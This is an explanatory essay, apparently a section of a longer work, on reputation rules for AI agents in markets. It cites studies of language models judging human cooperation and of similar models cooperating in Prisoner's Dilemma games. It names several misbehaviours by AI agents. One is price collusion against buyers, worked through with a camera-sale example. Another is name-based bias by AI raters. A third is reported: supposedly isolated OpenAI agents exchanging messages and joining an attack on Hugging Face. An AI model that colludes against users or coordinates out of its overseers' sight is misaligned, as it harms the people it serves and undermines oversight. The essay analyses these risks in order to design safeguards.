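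Any reputation rule has to count how people treat AI agents. If cheating an agent doesn't harm a person's reputation, people could cooperate with each other while exploiting agents, and the agents' operators would bear the losses.

### AI raters and human raters

An AI can also influence people by judging their conduct. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 language models to judge whether someone who had helped or refused to help another person was good or bad. The researchers used 43,200 prompts that varied the names, the situation and the recipient's reputation. Nearly all the models approved of helping a good person and disapproved of refusing one, but they disagreed about helping or refusing a bad one.

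Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people who all adopted one judge's verdicts, with *b* set to five times *c* and an error rate of 1%. The table shows how often they cooperated.

| Rule | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Cooperation | Models near this rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% | Many model families were moving towards it |
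| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% | Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, in part |

Llama 3.3 had the best result with a central record but produced almost no cooperation when each person formed a separate opinion. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule held up better because it ignores the recipient's reputation, so disagreements about one person don't spread to others. The best model for judging reputations in a central record may therefore be a poor choice for a market where each participant keeps a separate record.

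Gossip can reduce disagreement. In the model, a randomly chosen person sometimes adopts someone else's opinions. After people have done this once each on average, 37% of the original disagreements remain, and after three times each, 5% remain.

These models are now old, and the simulation assumes that people always accept an AI's verdict. The study also doesn't show whether people judge by the same rules as the models. Researchers could test this by asking people the same questions, but people's assessment rules also differ, so their answers wouldn't provide a single standard.

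If a platform's raters follow different rules, a shop that turns away a buyer for filing false complaints could keep or lose its good reputation depending on who rates it. The platform could avoid this by giving every rater the same rule and access to the buyer's record.

A platform could also instruct AI raters, but this can have unexpected effects. When Pires and colleagues told models to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring, which was only moderately successful with a shared record. Nearly all the models also judged people somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested. A platform that lets AI agents rate people should therefore hide names from the raters and allow appeals.

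Raters also have to decide whether to blame an agent's act on its principal. Dvorak and colleagues found that people often let ChatGPT decide for them, especially when their partner wouldn't know. They may have expected worse treatment if they disclosed using ChatGPT, but we can't infer from this whom the partner would have blamed for a bad decision.

An experiment could describe a shop's agent that took a buyer's money and sent nothing. Some raters would read that the shop's owner had ordered this, and others that the operator's update had caused it. If raters blamed the owner in both cases, she would have a reason to supervise her agent, but her reputation would also suffer for other people's mistakes. If they blamed only the agent, she could use it to cheat buyers and then replace it, unless a court held her liable.

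### When similar agents cooperate against people

Some agents may cooperate with each other because they run on similar models, without needing any record of past conduct. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, first telling each model how similar it was to the other player on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% but stopped at higher scores, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random. The study took only ten samples per setting, so small differences mean little.

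The cooperative models often reasoned that if a similar agent was likely to make the same choice, their own cooperation was a sign that it would cooperate too. Kundu and colleagues turn this into an equilibrium condition. Let *s* be the chance that the other agent makes the same change of plan. In their game, each agent gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3. An agent that abandons mutual cooperation then expects

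1 × *s* + 3 × (1 − *s*) = 3 − 2*s*,

which is less than 2 if *s* is above one half. Decision theorists dispute this reasoning, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

Similarity scores can work well for getting agents to cooperate. With scores based on the models' answers to moral questions or personality tests, agents achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. With either version of reputation in the CoopEval experiment, agents achieved no more than 32%, although the two studies used different models.

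But when the prompt said that the score came from coin tosses or die rolls, only two of the five models tested treated it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. A cheat could therefore win an agent's cooperation with a made-up score. Models also overestimated how similar they were to each other. On a hard exam where their answers often differed, scores based on actual agreement led to almost no cooperation, but when the models judged their similarity themselves from each other's answers and explanations, they secured 62% of the possible gain.

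Cooperation between agents can also hurt the people they deal with. Suppose two shops' agents compete to sell a camera that cost each shop $150, and each can charge $250 or $230. If they charge the same price, each has an even chance of making the sale, so each expects a profit of $50 at the higher price and $40 at the lower. An agent that undercuts the other gets the sale and earns $80. Ordinary competition therefore leads both to charge $230.

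If the agents reason as in Kundu's model, both asking $250 becomes an equilibrium once *s* reaches 75%, and above 80% that is the only equilibrium. The buyer then pays $20 more, even though the agents have never exchanged a message. An ID that lists each seller's underlying model could give the agents the information they need to do this.

This is a prediction about markets rather than an experimental result, because no humans took part in Kundu's games. Labels could also matter in other ways. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, gave up more for a "continuation" of itself than for a "fork". Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties. According to the AI evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages and took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

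### Who sees the ID and who keeps the record

A platform could show different parts of an ID to different parties, as Chan and colleagues suggest. It could then hide each seller's model from competitors and still tell buyers that the seller is an AI and who is responsible for it. Hiding the model would make it harder for sellers to coordinate on prices, but it would also prevent some useful cooperation between similar agents. If the platform hid the model from buyers too, it would have to warn them about faults that affect every shop using that model.

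However, a seller could uncover the secret by posing as a buyer to read a competitor's ID, or by guessing the model from the agent's writing. A platform could limit messages between competing sellers, but this would also hinder legitimate deals, such as one shop buying stock from another.

Choosing who keeps the records involves a similar compromise. If agents keep private lists of whom to trust, people can't see whether the agents are favouring one another or shutting someone out. An independent keeper could investigate both, but people would have to trust it with a detailed history of their dealings.

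A public record can also help sellers keep prices high by showing them who has undercut the others. To make this harder, the record's keeper could publish delivery results immediately but hold back the price of each sale for a month. Buyers would then find it harder to judge whether an offer was fair.

AI raters need checking too, because they might favour agents like themselves. If a seller scores 0.95 with raters that run on the same model as it does and 0.80 with everyone else, the keeper should investigate. The difference wouldn't prove bias, since similar agents may misunderstand each other less often. The keeper could have independent checkers inspect a sample of the same sales, or limit the total weight of raters that share a model. That limit would discard useful evidence if most buyers used that model, and the keeper would need to know which model each rater runs.
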